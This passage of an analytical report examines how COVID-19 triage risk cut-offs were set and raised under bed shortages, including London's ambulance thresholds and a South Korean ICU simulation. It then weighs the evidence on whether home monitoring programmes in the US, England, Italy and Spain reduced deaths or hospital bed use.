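The formula also works in reverse. Most emergency doctors in the survey mentioned earlier would send home a patient with chest pain only if the risk of a major heart problem was 1% or less. That implies they considered a missed case at least 99 times as bad as a needless admission.

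Raising the cut-off from 2% to 5.8% affects many people. Among men who are feverish but not breathless and have normal blood pressure, RECAP-GP's weights imply that a 2% cut-off would mean admitting those over about 28, and a 5.8% cut-off those over about 55. This is only an illustration, because RECAP predicts hospital admission, which is more common than serious illness. The example also suggests that 2% would have been too low for any health service to apply to that score in a pandemic.

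### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the patient's risk, *p*, as known. If a patient's risk is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, the average is 4%, and under a 5.8% cut-off the patient stays at home. A measurement that showed which risk was correct would change the decision for half of such patients. When estimates are this uncertain, an oxygen reading or an examination may help more than changing the cut-off.

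It also assumes a single, final decision, but a patient at home can still go into hospital later. If monitoring caught half of the serious cases early enough to prevent the harm, *C*₂ would in effect halve, and the cut-off would rise to 3.9% in normal times and 10.9% during the shortage. A service that used these higher cut-offs would be relying on the monitoring to work.

Harm to other patients is harder to include. The example counts a bed as wasted only if its occupant didn't need it, but in a full hospital every admission uses a bed that someone else might need. Let *D* be the harm that each admission does to other patients. The cut-off becomes (*C*₁ + *D*) ÷ (*C*₁ + *C*₂), which is 6% if *D* is twice the original *C*₁. That is close to 5.8%, so the choice of version makes little difference at low risks. But *D* is hard to estimate. A witness told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that having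 too many critical care patients at once appeared to be associated with lower survival. This supports a value above zero, but an association cannot show how much harm one extra admission does.

### Beds freed and cases missed

The number of beds a policy frees equals the admissions it avoids each day multiplied by the average length of stay. If 40 patients a day stay at home and each would have spent five days in hospital, the policy frees 200 beds. Of these, 40 are free on the first day, 80 by the second and all 200 from the fifth.

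The number of serious cases among those patients depends on their average risk:

| Average risk of the 40 patients a day | Serious cases left at home per week | Bed-days freed per serious case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8 | 500 |
| 2% | 5.6 | 250 |
| 4% | 11.2 | 125 |
| 6% | 16.8 | 83 |
| 10% | 28.0 | 50 |

Each further rise in the cut-off keeps sicker people at home, so it frees fewer bed-days per serious case missed. Not every missed case leads to preventable harm, because some patients would have become just as ill in hospital and others would get there in time.

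The figure of 200 beds is probably also too high. At an average risk of 4%, 1.6 of the 40 patients become seriously ill. If they arrive late and stay for 15 days each, they fill 24 of the freed beds. Low-risk patients tend to have short stays. If the patients kept at home would have stayed only two days, the policy would free 80 beds before allowing for late arrivals, with the same number of missed cases.

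### The South Korean simulation

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2021) used a simulation in *Optimal triage for COVID-19 patients under limited healthcare resources* to find the cut-offs that minimised deaths. These cut-offs were for choosing between intensive care and a general ward, so they do not apply directly to people at home. But the problem is the same, because a bed given to a low-risk patient may not be free when a high-risk patient arrives.

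They first built a model from the records of 5,601 people who tested positive in South Korea up to April 2020, about half of those diagnosed by then. Of these, 271 (4.8%) became severely ill, which roughly meant needing a ventilator or dying. The 37 inputs, recorded at diagnosis, covered age, sex, body mass index, pulse, temperature, blood pressure, symptoms, existing illnesses and blood results, but not oxygen saturation.

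Kim and colleagues compared logistic regression, the kind of weighted sum that RECAP uses, with XGBoost, which builds small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.938 and XGBoost 0.965. An XGBoost version with 17 inputs did almost as well (0.963). At a specificity of 90%, it identified 88% of the severe cases, and 31% of the patients it flagged became severely ill. A version with 11 inputs and no blood results, which would be easier to use outside hospital, had an AUC of 0.942 and a sensitivity of 81%.

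These scores are high, but nearly half of the patients were under 50, and such a mixed group is easier to rank than one made up of people already sick enough for hospital. The full model reached an AUC of 0.958 on 564 patients kept out of the training data, but only 29 of them were severely ill.

The simulation used the 17-input model and worked as follows:

1. Patients arrived over the course of an epidemic, each with a predicted risk of severe illness.
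2. Those above the cut-off went to intensive care if one of its 504 beds was free. Everyone else went to a general ward.
3. Severely ill patients had a 50.7% chance of dying in intensive care and a 99% chance elsewhere. All other patients survived.
4. The assumed stays averaged about 12 days for patients who died and 19 days for survivors.

Kim and colleagues ran this 20 times for each of four real patterns of cases from South Korea and for a set of invented epidemics in a population of 60,000. These differed in R0, the number of people each infected person infects at the start. For comparison, they used a cut-off of 1.3%, which maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity (the Youden index) but ignores the number of beds. The table's death rates for that cut-off are calculated from the published reductions.

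| Scenario | Best cut-off | Deaths at best cut-off | Deaths at 1.3% cut-off | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pattern 1 | 10% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 29.8% |
| Real pattern 2 | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| Real pattern 3 | 4% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 14.6% |
| Real pattern 4 | 24% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 20.9% |
| R0 of 1.5 | 2% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| R0 of 2 | 16% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 17.9% |
| R0 of 4 | 39% | 3.2% | 3.9% | 18.1% |
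| R0 of 6 | 43% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| R0 of 8 | 62% | 4.2% | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| R0 of 10 | 66% | 4.2% | 4.5% | 6.9% |

The best cut-off was higher when the virus spread faster. A cut-off that was too low filled intensive care with patients who would have survived without it, while one that was too high sent severely ill patients to a general ward when intensive care beds were empty. In the invented epidemics, the cut-off mattered most when the shortage of beds was moderate. There were usually enough beds when the virus spread slowly. When it spread very fast, about 2,900 severely ill patients needed intensive care within a short time and there were only 504 beds, so most went without one whatever the cut-off.

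By this formula, if the predicted risks are accurate, a best cut-off of 2% means a missed case is 49 times as bad as a needless admission, while a best cut-off of 16% means it is only about five times as bad. Raising R0 from 1.5 to 2 therefore made a needless admission about nine times as harmful relative to a missed case, more than the tripling in the example above.

The sizes of the death rates are less reliable. If 4.8% of patients are severely ill and at least 50.7% of those die, the overall death rate must be at least about 2.5%, even with unlimited beds, but four of the ten results are lower. The published assumptions do not explain the gap. The simulation may have included fewer severe cases than the original data or missed some deaths.

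The benefit of a good cut-off also depends on the assumption that 99% of severely ill patients die without intensive care. If more of them survived on general wards, a better choice of patients would save fewer lives. The simulation did not let ward patients move to intensive care if they got worse. Kim and colleagues also picked the best single cut-off for each epidemic knowing its whole course, whereas a real service would have to set one before it knew how many patients were coming. Even among the four real patterns, the best cut-off ranged from 1% to 24%.

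### How London changed its cut-off

On 16 March 2020, Londoners made more than 7,900 emergency calls, compared with about 5,800 a day earlier in the month. At the peak, 500 patients were waiting for an ambulance, about four times the usual number. *Witness Statement of Dr Fenella Wrigley* (Wrigley, 2023), by the chief medical officer of the London Ambulance Service, describes how the service responded. There was no validated national guidance for assessing COVID-19 patients before they reached hospital, so the service adapted a draft flow chart that ambulance medical directors had shared. The service wanted to help crews assess a very large number of patients and to make sure that people with other emergencies still got an ambulance. The second aim concerns harm to other patients, which is hard to include in the formula.

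Ambulance crews first calculated NEWS2, an early warning score that gives points for abnormal breathing, oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness. The BBC's *Fears some ambulances 'left Covid patients at home'* reports that crews would normally rush anyone with a score of five or more to hospital, but that from 18 March many patients with suspected COVID-19 and a score of up to seven could stay at home. Wrigley puts the limit slightly lower, at scores below seven, and says crews then had to check a second score, CRB-65, which is based on confusion, very fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over.

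A 50-year-old with an oxygen saturation of 92%, 24 breaths a minute, a temperature of 38.5°C and a pulse of 100 scores 6 on NEWS2 (2 + 2 + 1 + 1) and zero on CRB-65. This patient would usually have been taken to hospital, but could stay at home under the new tool. By November 2020, England's home oximetry scheme was telling patients with a 92% reading to call the emergency services.

Over the Easter weekend in April, the service lowered the cut-off again. The BBC reports that patients with a wider range of symptoms and a score of three to five were now to go to hospital for assessment. Wrigley attributes the new guidance to what crews and hospitals had learned, including that some patients had silent hypoxia. So the service seems to have lowered the cut-off because it had underestimated the risk to patients, rather than because more beds had become free. By February 2021, crews had to involve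 a senior clinician before leaving anyone over 65 or in another high-risk group at home.

The BBC also describes Anand Punja, a fit 45-year-old whose oxygen saturation was 92% on the eighth day of his illness. His wife says a crew refused to take him to hospital on 30 March. When the same crew returned two days later, she asked what it would take to get him admitted, and they told her he would have to be "blue lipped and in cardiac arrest". They then took him to hospital, where he spent five days on oxygen and intravenous antibiotics. The ambulance service would not comment on his case. His NEWS2 score is unknown, so it is unclear whether the crew were following the tool.

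It is hard to tell whether London needed the higher cut-off. Northwick Park, a large hospital in north-west London, reported that its critical care unit was full the day after the guidance came out. But an emergency doctor told the BBC that the NHS in London had room for seriously ill patients and her department was quieter than expected. If both accounts are right, a single cut-off for the whole city was too high for some hospitals. In a 2021 article that HSSIB quotes, Goyal, Mansab and colleagues similarly argued that England's national triage restricted access to care even in areas with relatively little demand.

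Nobody has established how many Londoners came to harm as a result. A paramedic told the BBC that some patients crews had left at home later died suddenly, but she had no count. When an MP asked in May 2020 how the national ambulance guidance had affected illness and deaths, the government replied that it had made no national assessment, according to UK Parliament's *Ambulance Services* (2020). The reply did not cover London's own tool. In Yorkshire, 7.9% of the people crews attended but did not take to hospital died or needed organ support, above even the 5.8% cut-off in the example. Some of them may have refused to go. In London, more patients refused hospital against a crew's advice between February 2020 and January 2021 than before.

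### Who may raise the cut-off?

London's ambulance service set out its new cut-off in a dated document, so its staff knew the limit and others could later criticise it. The change on the 111 line was harder to trace, because HSIB had only clinicians' impressions as evidence. Almost 130,000 more callers received advice that amounted to self-care in March 2020 than in March 2019, a rise of 75%. This is weak evidence of a higher cut-off, because many more people with mild symptoms were calling.

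The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, found that the government had made no explicit decision in advance about how much risk to tolerate in such an emergency. Individual clinicians therefore had to decide, but those on the telephone could not see how many beds were free that day and usually never learned what happened to the patient. Two clinicians could also reach opposite decisions about patients with the same risk.

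NHS Pathways had one control that worked differently, the "level 4 switch" of 30 March 2020. It sent callers who qualified for a less urgent ambulance to a clinician first, and providers could use it only when NHS England told them to, so it was at least clear who was responsible. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Clinical Response Model COVID Development Proposal* (2020) shows that an ambulance service was also drafting a "clinical pandemic escalation plan" that March, at its medical director's request. The draft was marked as sensitive, so patients would not have known about it.

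A regional health authority is probably the best body to set the cut-off, because it can see both ambulance demand and bed supply. It could set limits in advance and give each increase an end date, so that the increase would not continue after beds became free. Clinicians would still need to be able to override the limit for a patient who looked worse than their score, as London's guidance allowed.

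### Should patients be told?

HSIB suggested that health leaders should "understand and articulate adjustments in risk tolerance and thresholds" in a crisis. It made this a safety observation, which is weaker than a formal recommendation, and did not say that leaders should tell patients about these changes. The 111 service came close to telling them when it added wording to its script about what the NHS needed, but callers could not tell whether they were at low risk or whether the service would have sent them to a doctor a month earlier.

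Wrigley says the results of London's tool were meant to be part of a decision made with patients, their families and carers. Patients can't properly share in that decision unless they know that a crew would normally have taken them to hospital. The main argument against telling them is that they may hesitate to call again if they hear that hospitals are full, and many were already afraid to go. But a higher cut-off leaves sicker people at home, so knowing when to call matters more. A crew could tell a patient that hospitals are under pressure, that it would usually have taken someone with these readings to hospital, and exactly which changes should prompt another call.

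The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems* recommends that governments publish their plans for extra emergency capacity and review them every three years. Extra capacity would reduce the need to raise the cut-off. The plans could also state how far the cut-off may rise if that capacity runs out, which would let the public debate the limits before anyone has to apply them.

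## Did monitoring at home lower deaths or spare hospital beds?

When beds run short, a health service that leaves sicker patients at home depends on monitoring to catch those who get worse. Several studies found that monitored patients were less likely to die, but those patients may have been healthier or more watchful to begin with, and England's national figures show no fall in deaths. The evidence that monitoring spared beds is weaker, because in most comparisons monitored patients went into hospital more often than other patients.

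Penn Medicine designed COVID Watch, its text-message scheme, to help people recover at home and to keep hospital capacity free, according to Otto's university news story, *Automated texting system saved lives weekly during first COVID surge*. Otto also reports that people who enrolled were "68% less likely to die" than those who did not.

### Where the 68% comes from

*Comparative Effectiveness of an Automated Text Messaging Service for Monitoring COVID-19* (Delgado, Morgan and colleagues, 2021) compared 3,488 people who enrolled in COVID Watch with 4,377 who had usual care, meaning they sought help themselves if they got worse. All had tested positive outside hospital between 23 March and 30 November 2020.

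| | COVID Watch (3,488) | Usual care (4,377) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days | 3 (0.09%) | 12 (0.27%) |
| Of these, deaths outside hospital | 0 | 6 |
| Deaths within 60 days | 5 (0.14%) | 16 (0.37%) |
| Average time from test to first emergency visit | 6.6 days | 8.9 days |

To make the groups comparable, the researchers estimated each person's chance of enrolling from age, sex, illnesses, income and other recorded facts. They then gave more weight to people who had been unlikely to end up in their group. After this adjustment, the odds ratio for death within 30 days was 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.72), which corresponds to the 68% figure. In absolute terms, there were 1.8 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients at 30 days and 2.5 fewer at 60 days.

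The result is based on very few deaths. If people in COVID Watch had died at the same rate as those under usual care, about ten would have died within 30 days instead of three. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 0.31 with a confidence interval from about 0.09 to 1.11, which is compatible with no effect. Weighting hardly changed the estimate but narrowed the interval, and that extra precision is hard to trust with only three deaths in one group.

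Otto also writes that the scheme saved a life every three or four days, but that rate applies only to the busiest weeks. Delgado and colleagues estimated one life saved for every 400 people enrolled, which works out at about nine over the study's eight months, or roughly one a month.

COVID Watch could plausibly have lowered deaths by getting patients to hospital sooner. After adjustment, its patients reached an emergency department 1.9 days sooner than those under usual care. Those treated with dexamethasone, a steroid that lowers deaths in severe COVID-19, received it three days sooner. In an account published by Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, the team suggests that the nurses' calls overcame patients' fear of going to hospital. The six deaths outside hospital under usual care fit that explanation. However, patients who arrived at an earlier stage should have been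 less ill, but in Penn's own emergency departments the two groups had similar vital signs and a similar need for ventilators.

The way the researchers counted visits may also explain part of the earlier arrival. Chaiyachati and colleagues explain that emergency doctors could enrol patients in COVID Watch. Follow-up began on the day of the test, an average of 1.8 days before enrolment. An emergency visit at which a doctor enrolled the patient could therefore have counted as an early visit by a COVID Watch patient.

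### Who joins a monitoring scheme?

Selection bias arises when people who receive a service differ from those who don't in ways that affect the outcome. At Penn, the recorded differences mostly suggest that enrolled patients were at higher risk. These patients were heavier, lived in poorer neighbourhoods and had more diabetes and high blood pressure. Delgado and colleagues argue that any remaining bias would probably have hidden some of the benefit. They calculated that an unrecorded factor would have to change the odds of enrolling 1.8-fold to overturn their result, which they thought unlikely.

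But they did not know how ill people felt when tested, and that could well have had such an effect. Clinicians enrolled some patients, while others accepted an automated text offer after testing positive. People who accept such an offer may also be quicker to seek help even without one.

Five enrolled people died by day 60, two of whom had never answered a text. The death rate was 0.43% among people who never answered and 0.10% among those who answered at least once. Delgado and colleagues see this as a sign that using the service protected people. The difference could also arise if people who reply to texts are healthier, and two deaths are too few to tell.

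The delay before enrolment also introduces immortal time bias. Patients had to be alive, and usually still at home, to join COVID Watch, so someone who collapsed the day after the test, before being enrolled, would count as a usual-care patient. Few people become critically ill so soon after an outpatient test, but with only 12 deaths under usual care, one or two such cases would affect the comparison.

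### England before and after the oximeters

England's rollout gave researchers a way to avoid selection bias, because the NHS introduced COVID Oximetry @home everywhere within a few weeks. Nuffield Trust's *CO@h evaluation* (2021) lists three teams that evaluated the programme. One, Beaney and colleagues, studied 217,650 people in 106 areas who tested positive with symptoms between October 2020 and early May 2021. All were at least 65 or at especially high risk, and none lived in a care home.

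The researchers used a stepped-wedge design, in which every area eventually starts the programme but on different dates. Researchers using this design compare outcomes before and after each area's start, and use the areas still waiting to estimate what would have changed anyway. The starting order was not randomised, as it would be in a stepped-wedge trial. The first area started on 20 November 2020 and the last by 10 January 2021. The researchers counted every eligible person, enrolled or not, so the comparison did not depend on which patients chose to take part.

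Before their area started the programme, 2.0% of people died within 28 days of a positive test, compared with 2.9% afterwards. That rise does not mean that the oximeters did harm, because the more dangerous Alpha variant became dominant in December, just as the programme was spreading. After adjusting for the month of the test and patients' characteristics, Beaney and colleagues found no clear change in the odds of death (odds ratio 1.06, 0.93 to 1.21). The odds of an emergency department visit and of an emergency admission both rose by 12%. Among people admitted, the odds of needing critical care rose by 24%, and stays were no shorter.

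Adjusting for the month could remove only part of the variant's effect. Every area had started home monitoring by 10 January, so the comparison between areas depends on about seven weeks when the epidemic was changing fast.

### How low enrolment hides an effect

Low enrolment was the bigger difficulty. Local services reported 5,527 enrolments, or 2.5% of eligible people. Some services sent no data, so the true share was probably higher. Among the 142,750 people who tested positive after the service had started in their area, the recorded share was 3.9%.

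If a share *c* of the population enrols, and the programme multiplies their risk by *r*, then it multiplies the risk of the whole population by

1 − *c*(1 − *r*),

assuming that those who enrol start with an average risk. Suppose the programme halved deaths among the people it enrolled. With *c* at 3.9%, deaths in the whole population would fall by only 2%. The confidence interval runs from a 7% fall in the odds to a 21% rise, so the study could not have detected even this large benefit.

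The same formula gives reason to doubt that the programme caused the 12% rise in the odds of admission, which corresponds to a rise of about 10% in risk. Enrolled patients would have had to be admitted at nearly four times the usual rate to produce that rise. Beaney and colleagues accept that, if the enrolment figure is right, their estimates probably reflect changes outside the programme.

In the 16 areas with higher enrolment (at least 10%), the estimates moved in the expected direction but were very imprecise. The odds ratio was 0.91 for death (0.56 to 1.48) and 1.27 for admission (1.00 to 1.60).

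Sherlaw-Johnson, Georghiou and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of remote home monitoring of people with COVID-19*, tested whether deaths among people aged 65 and over fell further in areas of England that enrolled a larger share of new cases. Only 37 of the 135 areas had complete enrolment data, and these enrolled 5.9% of their cases. For each extra 10 percentage points of enrolment, deaths fell by 2% (from a 4% fall to a 1% rise) and admissions rose by 3% (from a 1% fall to a 7% rise).

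By the formula above, a 2% fall in deaths with 10% enrolled would mean 20% fewer deaths among the enrolled, with a range from 40% fewer to 10% more. At face value, this makes a halving of deaths among the enrolled unlikely. But enrolled patients probably had a lower risk than the average case in this study, which counted everyone over 65 with a positive test. Of these, 18.7% died, compared with 2.6% of the people in the national study. Many of those who died were presumably too ill or frail for home monitoring, so a larger benefit for the enrolled is still possible. Areas that enrolled more patients may also have had better-organised care in general.

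In the latest evaluation, *A synthetic control evaluation of the use of pulse oximeters* (December 2025), Conti, Pariza and colleagues compared six areas that enrolled at least 15% of eligible patients with 20 that enrolled less than 5%. They used trends in the low-enrolment areas to predict what would have happened in the other six had they also enrolled few people. They detected no difference in deaths, admissions, emergency visits or critical care. But the interval for deaths runs from 2.9 fewer to 8.7 more per 100 patients, so wide that it provides almost no evidence for or against a benefit of the size found at Penn.

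### Following the people who enrolled

Researchers can avoid this dilution by comparing enrolled patients with similar people who did not enrol, but this reintroduces selection bias. Beaney, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of a pulse oximetry remote monitoring programme on mortality*, made this comparison for patients whom English emergency departments had sent home. They excluded anyone who died or was admitted to hospital by the next day, then matched 639 patients enrolled in COVID Oximetry @home with 14,982 who were not, by age, sex, ethnicity, weight, deprivation, high-risk status and the timing of the test and visit. The enrolled patients had about half the odds of dying within 28 days (odds ratio 0.48, 0.25 to 0.93) but higher odds of hospital admission (1.59, 1.32 to 1.91).

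Before matching, 11 of the 743 enrolled patients had died, compared with about 20 expected at the death rate of patients who weren't enrolled. The researchers could not match patients on how ill they were, but they give two reasons to think the enrolled patients were no healthier than the others. First, if they had been healthier, admissions should have fallen along with deaths, but they did not. Second, doctors who can offer monitoring may send home sicker patients than doctors who can't.

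The first reason is weaker than it looks. Doctors may have enrolled patients with a better outlook, which would lower deaths, while the oximeters may also have prompted more of those patients to come back, which would raise admissions.

*Patient use of pulse oximetry to support management of COVID-19* (Rubinstein, Williams and colleagues, 2024) used routine records from Greater Manchester to imitate a randomised trial as closely as the records allowed. It compared 3,301 people aged 50 to 85 who received an oximeter with 46,552 who apparently did not. Within 28 days, 0.2% of the oximeter group had died, compared with 0.4% of the others (odds ratio 0.50, 0.25 to 0.98), but 3.9% of the oximeter group had an unplanned hospital admission, compared with 1.9% of the others (odds ratio 1.86, 1.54 to 2.25).

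Only two of the region's ten localities recorded enrolment reliably, so some patients in the comparison group may have had oximeters too. When the researchers compared patients within those two localities, both differences shrank, with odds ratios of 0.68 for death (0.34 to 1.38) and 1.36 for admission.

The one-year results are the best clue to selection bias. The gap in deaths had grown from about 2 per 1,000 patients at 28 days to 10 per 1,000, although monitoring normally lasted two weeks. The gap in admissions had also more than doubled. It is hard to see how two weeks with an oximeter would keep lowering deaths and raising admissions for months, though early treatment might prevent some lasting damage. People who look after their health and go to hospital readily would show this pattern with or without an oximeter.

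### The Milan result

The largest claimed benefit comes from Milan, where doctors telephoned patients regularly during the second wave. Foppiani, Calcaterra and colleagues (2025) report in *Telemedicine and Mortality Reduction During COVID-19* that 31 of 2,431 monitored patients died (1.3%), compared with 104 of 3,586 others (2.9%). The monitored patients were older, with a median age of 58 against 44, and 37% of them were at high risk of needing hospital, against 4.7% of the others. After adjustment for these differences, the monitored patients' odds of death were about 93% lower (odds ratio 0.07).

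A telephone service is unlikely to prevent nine deaths in ten, since many patients die even after prompt hospital treatment. The adjustment is valid only if two people with the same age and recorded illnesses had the same chance of dying, which was probably untrue in Milan. The unmonitored group's death rate of 2.9% is very high for a median age of 44, which suggests that the group included people far sicker than their records showed. People in this group went unmonitored because they lived outside the service's area or because it was full. If the service was slow to reach some patients in busy weeks, those who died before it reached them may also have been counted as unmonitored.

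The outcome measured was death during home isolation. If this excluded patients who died after being transferred to hospital, a service that sent dying patients there would have recorded fewer deaths even if it saved no one.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Deaths, monitored | Deaths, comparison group | Adjusted odds ratio for death | Effect on admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID Watch | 0.09% | 0.27% | 0.32 | More |
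| English emergency departments | 1.5% | 2.7% | 0.48 | Odds ratio 1.59 |
| Greater Manchester | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.50 | Odds ratio 1.86 |
| Milan | 1.3% | 2.9% | 0.07 | Not reported |
| England, after and before the start | 2.9% | 2.0% | 1.06 | Odds ratio 1.12 |

The first four studies compare individuals and the last compares whole populations, so most of the disagreement between them is only apparent. A programme would produce a result like the one in England's national study whether it halved deaths among 4% of patients or had no effect.

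The agreement among the first three studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because in all three, patients or clinicians decided who would be monitored. Healthier or more watchful people could have been more likely to join each time, and repeating the comparison in another city does not remove that bias.

Death rates also varied much more between studies than between groups within a study. Patients in the English emergency department study died at about ten times the rate of Penn's usual-care patients, since they had already felt ill enough to go to hospital. If monitoring works, it should save the most lives among patients like these, because a service that enrols mainly young people with mild symptoms has few deaths to prevent.

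### Programmes with no comparison group

Many services reported only on the patients they monitored. The largest such study here, *Implementation of a multisite, interdisciplinary remote patient monitoring program for ambulatory management* (Coffey, Christopherson and colleagues, 2021), covers 7,074 patients of the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Within 30 days, 11.4% visited an emergency department, 9.4% were admitted to hospital and 0.4% died. Coffey and colleagues call the programme feasible, safe and "associated with a low mortality rate".

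Mayo's program was feasible. Patients lived in 41 states, 79% of them used the equipment or app, and one nurse could look after 30 to 50 people. But without a comparison group, we can't tell whether a death rate of 0.4% was low for these patients. The rate was higher than the 0.27% among Penn's usual-care patients, but that isn't evidence of harm, because Mayo's patients included many who had just left hospital. They also included a low-risk group with a median age of 28.

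An English pilot shows how much these death rates depend on who joins. Clarke, Flott and colleagues (2021) analysed 908 patients at four sites in *Assessing the safety of home oximetry for COVID-19*. Majoor and Vorselaars (2023) report in their review, *Home monitoring of coronavirus disease 2019 patients in different phases of disease*, that 3.1% of these patients died. That is nearly eight times Mayo's rate, yet each programme's evaluators judged it safe.

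### Finding deterioration sooner fills beds

Penn LDI says the team built COVID Watch partly to relieve pressure on emergency departments. It also credits the programme with saving lives by sending patients there earlier and more often, which conflicts with that aim. Earlier and more frequent visits would be expected if monitoring mainly finds people who are getting worse without realising it. In that case, some of those patients would otherwise have died at home, and others would have recovered there without using a hospital bed.

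If the oximeters caused the whole difference at 28 days in Greater Manchester, they prevented about 2 deaths and added about 20 admissions for every 1,000 patients. With an average stay of nine days, that is 180 extra bed-days, or 90 for each death prevented. Most people would think this worthwhile, but the programme would not have relieved the region's hospitals.

Earlier treatment could still save beds if it made each stay much shorter. In the emergency department study, 22.7% of enrolled patients and 15.6% of the others were admitted to hospital. Total bed use would have stayed the same only if the enrolled patients' stays had been nearly a third shorter. Length of stay did not differ significantly between the groups in that study, the national study or the one in Greater Manchester. Smit and colleagues found shorter stays in their small Dutch oximeter trial, but warn that this may be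 due to chance.

It is unclear whether monitoring spared intensive care beds. In the emergency department study, enrolled patients who were admitted to hospital had 53% lower odds of needing critical care than other admitted patients, but this comparison excludes everyone who stayed at home. If monitoring brings in more patients with milder illness, the share of admitted patients needing critical care falls even when the number does not. Before matching, 1.5% of all enrolled patients went into critical care, close to the 1.7% of all the others. Beaney and colleagues conclude that the programme "should not be viewed as a pathway to prevent hospital attendance".

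The same problem affects any study that counts deaths only among hospital patients. Rubinstein and colleagues describe one such study of 748 patients, in which those monitored before admission had 79% lower odds of dying. Some of them may have arrived less ill than the unmonitored patients.

### Studies that found fewer admissions

A few studies, however, found fewer hospital admissions among monitored patients. Majoor and Vorselaars summarise two from the United States. In the first, 2.4% of patients who activated a monitoring app were admitted, compared with 3.9% of those who were invited but never activated it. In the second, from the Mayo Clinic, 13.7% of patients who used the monitoring equipment were admitted, compared with 18% of matched patients who did not, and average costs were about $1,260 lower for those who used it. Both studies compare people who took part with people who did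 not, and this kind of comparison is the most open to selection bias. At Penn, people who ignored the texts also did worse than those who answered.

The best evidence that home monitoring spares hospital beds comes from Galicia, in north-western Spain. *Efficacy of Telemedicine and Telemonitoring in At-Home Monitoring of Patients with COVID-19* (Casariego-Vales, Blanco-López and colleagues, 2021) compared the health area around the city of Lugo with the rest of the region during the winter wave of 2020–21. In Lugo, doctors checked the records of every new case and offered monitoring to people over 65 or with conditions such as diabetes. Nurses followed 1,187 patients, 27% of the area's cases, and watched those at highest risk most closely.

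| | Lugo area | Rest of Galicia |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed cases | 4,384 | 42,669 |
| Visited an emergency department | 12.6% | 13.7% |
| Admitted to hospital | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Average stay | 8.2 days | 10.5 days |
| Died in hospital, among those admitted | 11.5% | 16.5% |

Multiplying the admission rate by the average stay gives about 490 bed-days per 1,000 cases in Lugo, 36% fewer than the 760 elsewhere. These figures cover every diagnosed case in each area, so which patients within Lugo chose monitoring doesn't bias the comparison.

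However, this compares one area with six others, and Lugo's hospitals may have discharged patients sooner even before the pandemic. Casariego-Vales and colleagues give no pre-pandemic figures to check this. Most of the saving comes from shorter stays, which they suggest were possible because patients were monitored after discharge. The other areas also used the software to some extent, so the comparison tests how Lugo organised its care more than whether monitoring works.

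The paper also reports fewer hospital admissions in Lugo (1.3 per 1,000 residents) than in the rest of Galicia (1.8), but this is weak evidence that monitoring reduced admissions. Lugo also had fewer diagnosed cases, about 13 per 1,000 residents compared with about 18, so it would have had fewer admissions per resident even without monitoring.

### Sending patients home sooner

England set up "virtual wards" so that hospitals could discharge patients earlier and monitor them at home. In *The impact of post-hospital remote monitoring of COVID-19 patients using pulse oximetry*, Georghiou, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2022) evaluated these wards using national hospital data. Majoor and Vorselaars report the results for 139,619 patients who left hospital between August 2020 and February 2021. Where a virtual ward was available, hospital stays were 5% longer (1% to 9%), and patients were no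 less likely to be readmitted.

A 5% increase is about ten hours on an eight-day stay, and it probably doesn't mean that virtual wards kept people in hospital longer. Some hospitals still counted patients as admitted while they were monitored at home, which lengthened their recorded stays. Many patients at hospitals with a virtual ward also never used it, which dilutes any effect, as in the national oximetry study. In their separate analysis of older patients, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues found almost no difference in length of stay between hospitals with a virtual ward and those without (1% longer with one, range 6.5% shorter to 9.1% longer).

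Small studies of patients who went home with oxygen are more encouraging. Majoor and Vorselaars earlier estimated that such a scheme in the Netherlands saved six hospital days per patient. They counted every day on oxygen at home as a hospital day saved, and they acknowledge that the estimate is probably too high because patients come off oxygen more slowly at home.

A Dutch randomised trial with 62 recovering patients avoided that assumption. Those sent home with monitoring spent 1.7 more days out of hospital over the following month than the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Doctors also sent some of the comparison group home with oxygen, which would have made a real difference harder to detect. But the monitored patients remained under the hospital's care for 14 days, compared with 10 for the others, so staff looked after them for longer even if their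 beds were free.
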